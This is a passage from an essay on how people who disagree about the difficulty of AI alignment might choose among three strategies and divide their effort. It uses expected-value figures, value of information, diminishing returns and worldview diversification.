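Research can provide some evidence about how difficult alignment is. Suppose an experiment succeeds, and success was twice as likely in a middling or easy world as in a hard one. The pessimist's credence in the hard world should then fall from 80% to 67%. B would now gain 0.0011 and C 0.0007, so one moderately informative result would change her choice.

Present experiments may be less informative than that. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. If so, success with today's systems is almost as likely when alignment is hard as when it is easy, so the pessimist should hardly change her mind. Transformer reports that the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but even the low end of his range for existential risk from AI is 5%. In *Alignment remains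 a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics, though he thinks it could come close.

The pessimist would benefit far more than the optimist from learning which world they are in before choosing. Both would then pick C in the hard world and B in the other two. The pessimist's average gain would be 0.0014, which is 78% more than she gets by choosing C now. The optimist's average gain would rise by only about 2%, because B is already the best choice in the worlds he considers likely.

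Some research can reveal the difficulty while also trying to reduce it. Anthropic, for example, planned to develop both safety techniques and ways to measure how safe AI systems are. Pessimists might therefore put some effort into measurement even if they expect to support C in the end.

### Dividing effort within a group

Suppose half the members of a group share the pessimist's beliefs, half share the optimist's, and they consider both sides equally likely to be right. If they average the gains, they get 0.0005 for A, 0.0023 for B and 0.00045 for C. B's average is more than four times either of the others, so disagreement alone doesn't give the group a reason to divide its effort.

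B has the highest average gain even if only one member in 20 is an optimist. The optimist thinks B gains 0.0040, while the pessimists think no strategy gains more than 0.0008, so the optimist's beliefs influence the average more than any one pessimist's. This may frustrate the pessimists, but it isn't a mistake if the group gives the optimist a 5% chance of being right, because the good B would do in that case outweighs C's small advantage in the other 95%.

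A better reason to divide effort is that added effort achieves less as more people work on a strategy. Suppose each unit of effort put into a strategy achieves half as much as the one before. A group that always puts its next unit where that unit achieves most would divide five units as follows.

| Beliefs used | Units for A | Units for B | Units for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's | 1 | 2 | 2 |
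| Optimist's | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Even a group of only pessimists would work on all three strategies. But if each further unit achieved 90% as much as the one before, the mixed group would put all five of its units into B. So the group needs to know how quickly each strategy runs out of good opportunities, and should count the work other people are already doing.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* gives a large funder's reasons for dividing its money among causes such as global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. One is that good opportunities within each cause run out. Another is option value, meaning that a funder already working in several areas can expand the right one quickly if its beliefs change. This would matter to the mixed group too, because if it put everything into B and later learned that alignment was hard, it would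 have nobody ready to work on C.

The funder also gives reasons to concentrate on one area. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but philanthropists face nothing quite like bankruptcy, so they can take bigger risks to do more good. The funder thinks smaller donors, and those with a strong conviction, may reasonably support a single area. A researcher choosing a career may also reasonably pick one of the three strategies, since her work is unlikely to use up the good opportunities in any of them.

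The pessimist's abilities may matter more than the differences in the table. If she were twice as good at alignment research as at anything else, A would gain about 0.0009 and become her best choice. Forethought expects personal fit to settle many career decisions, and thinks work on flourishing suits generalists who are comfortable in a messy field without established methods. A group can therefore divide its effort simply because its members have different skills.

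Moral disagreement is harder to handle than disagreement about alignment. Suppose a new member shares the pessimist's beliefs about AI but cares only about the 8 billion people now alive. For her, A saves 37 million lives on average, B saves none, and C saves 64 million. Averaging those figures with the optimist's 0.0040 requires deciding how many present lives a given improvement in the distant future is worth. Coefficient Giving doubts that any neutral scale exists for comparisons like this, so it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each view, and accepts that the result won't be the best possible by any single standard.

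The members could instead divide the budget and negotiate. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that the result would depend on who bargains best or is most stubborn. He suspects that a funder would often satisfy its own preferences better by deciding how much it values the different outcomes relative to each other, then pursuing the greatest total value. This is good advice for the pessimist and the optimist, who already value the same things, but it helps less when a group's members can't agree on the relative values. Stating those values would at least show how much value each compromise gives up.

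Negotiation could still prevent members from undermining one another. If C lowers the chance of survival by a percentage point in middling and easy worlds, the optimist would rather the group did nothing than work on C. Removing that harm would gain 0.0002 by the pessimist's estimates and 0.0009 by the optimist's. The optimist therefore has good reason to spend some of his own time making C safer, even though he would never choose to pursue C himself.
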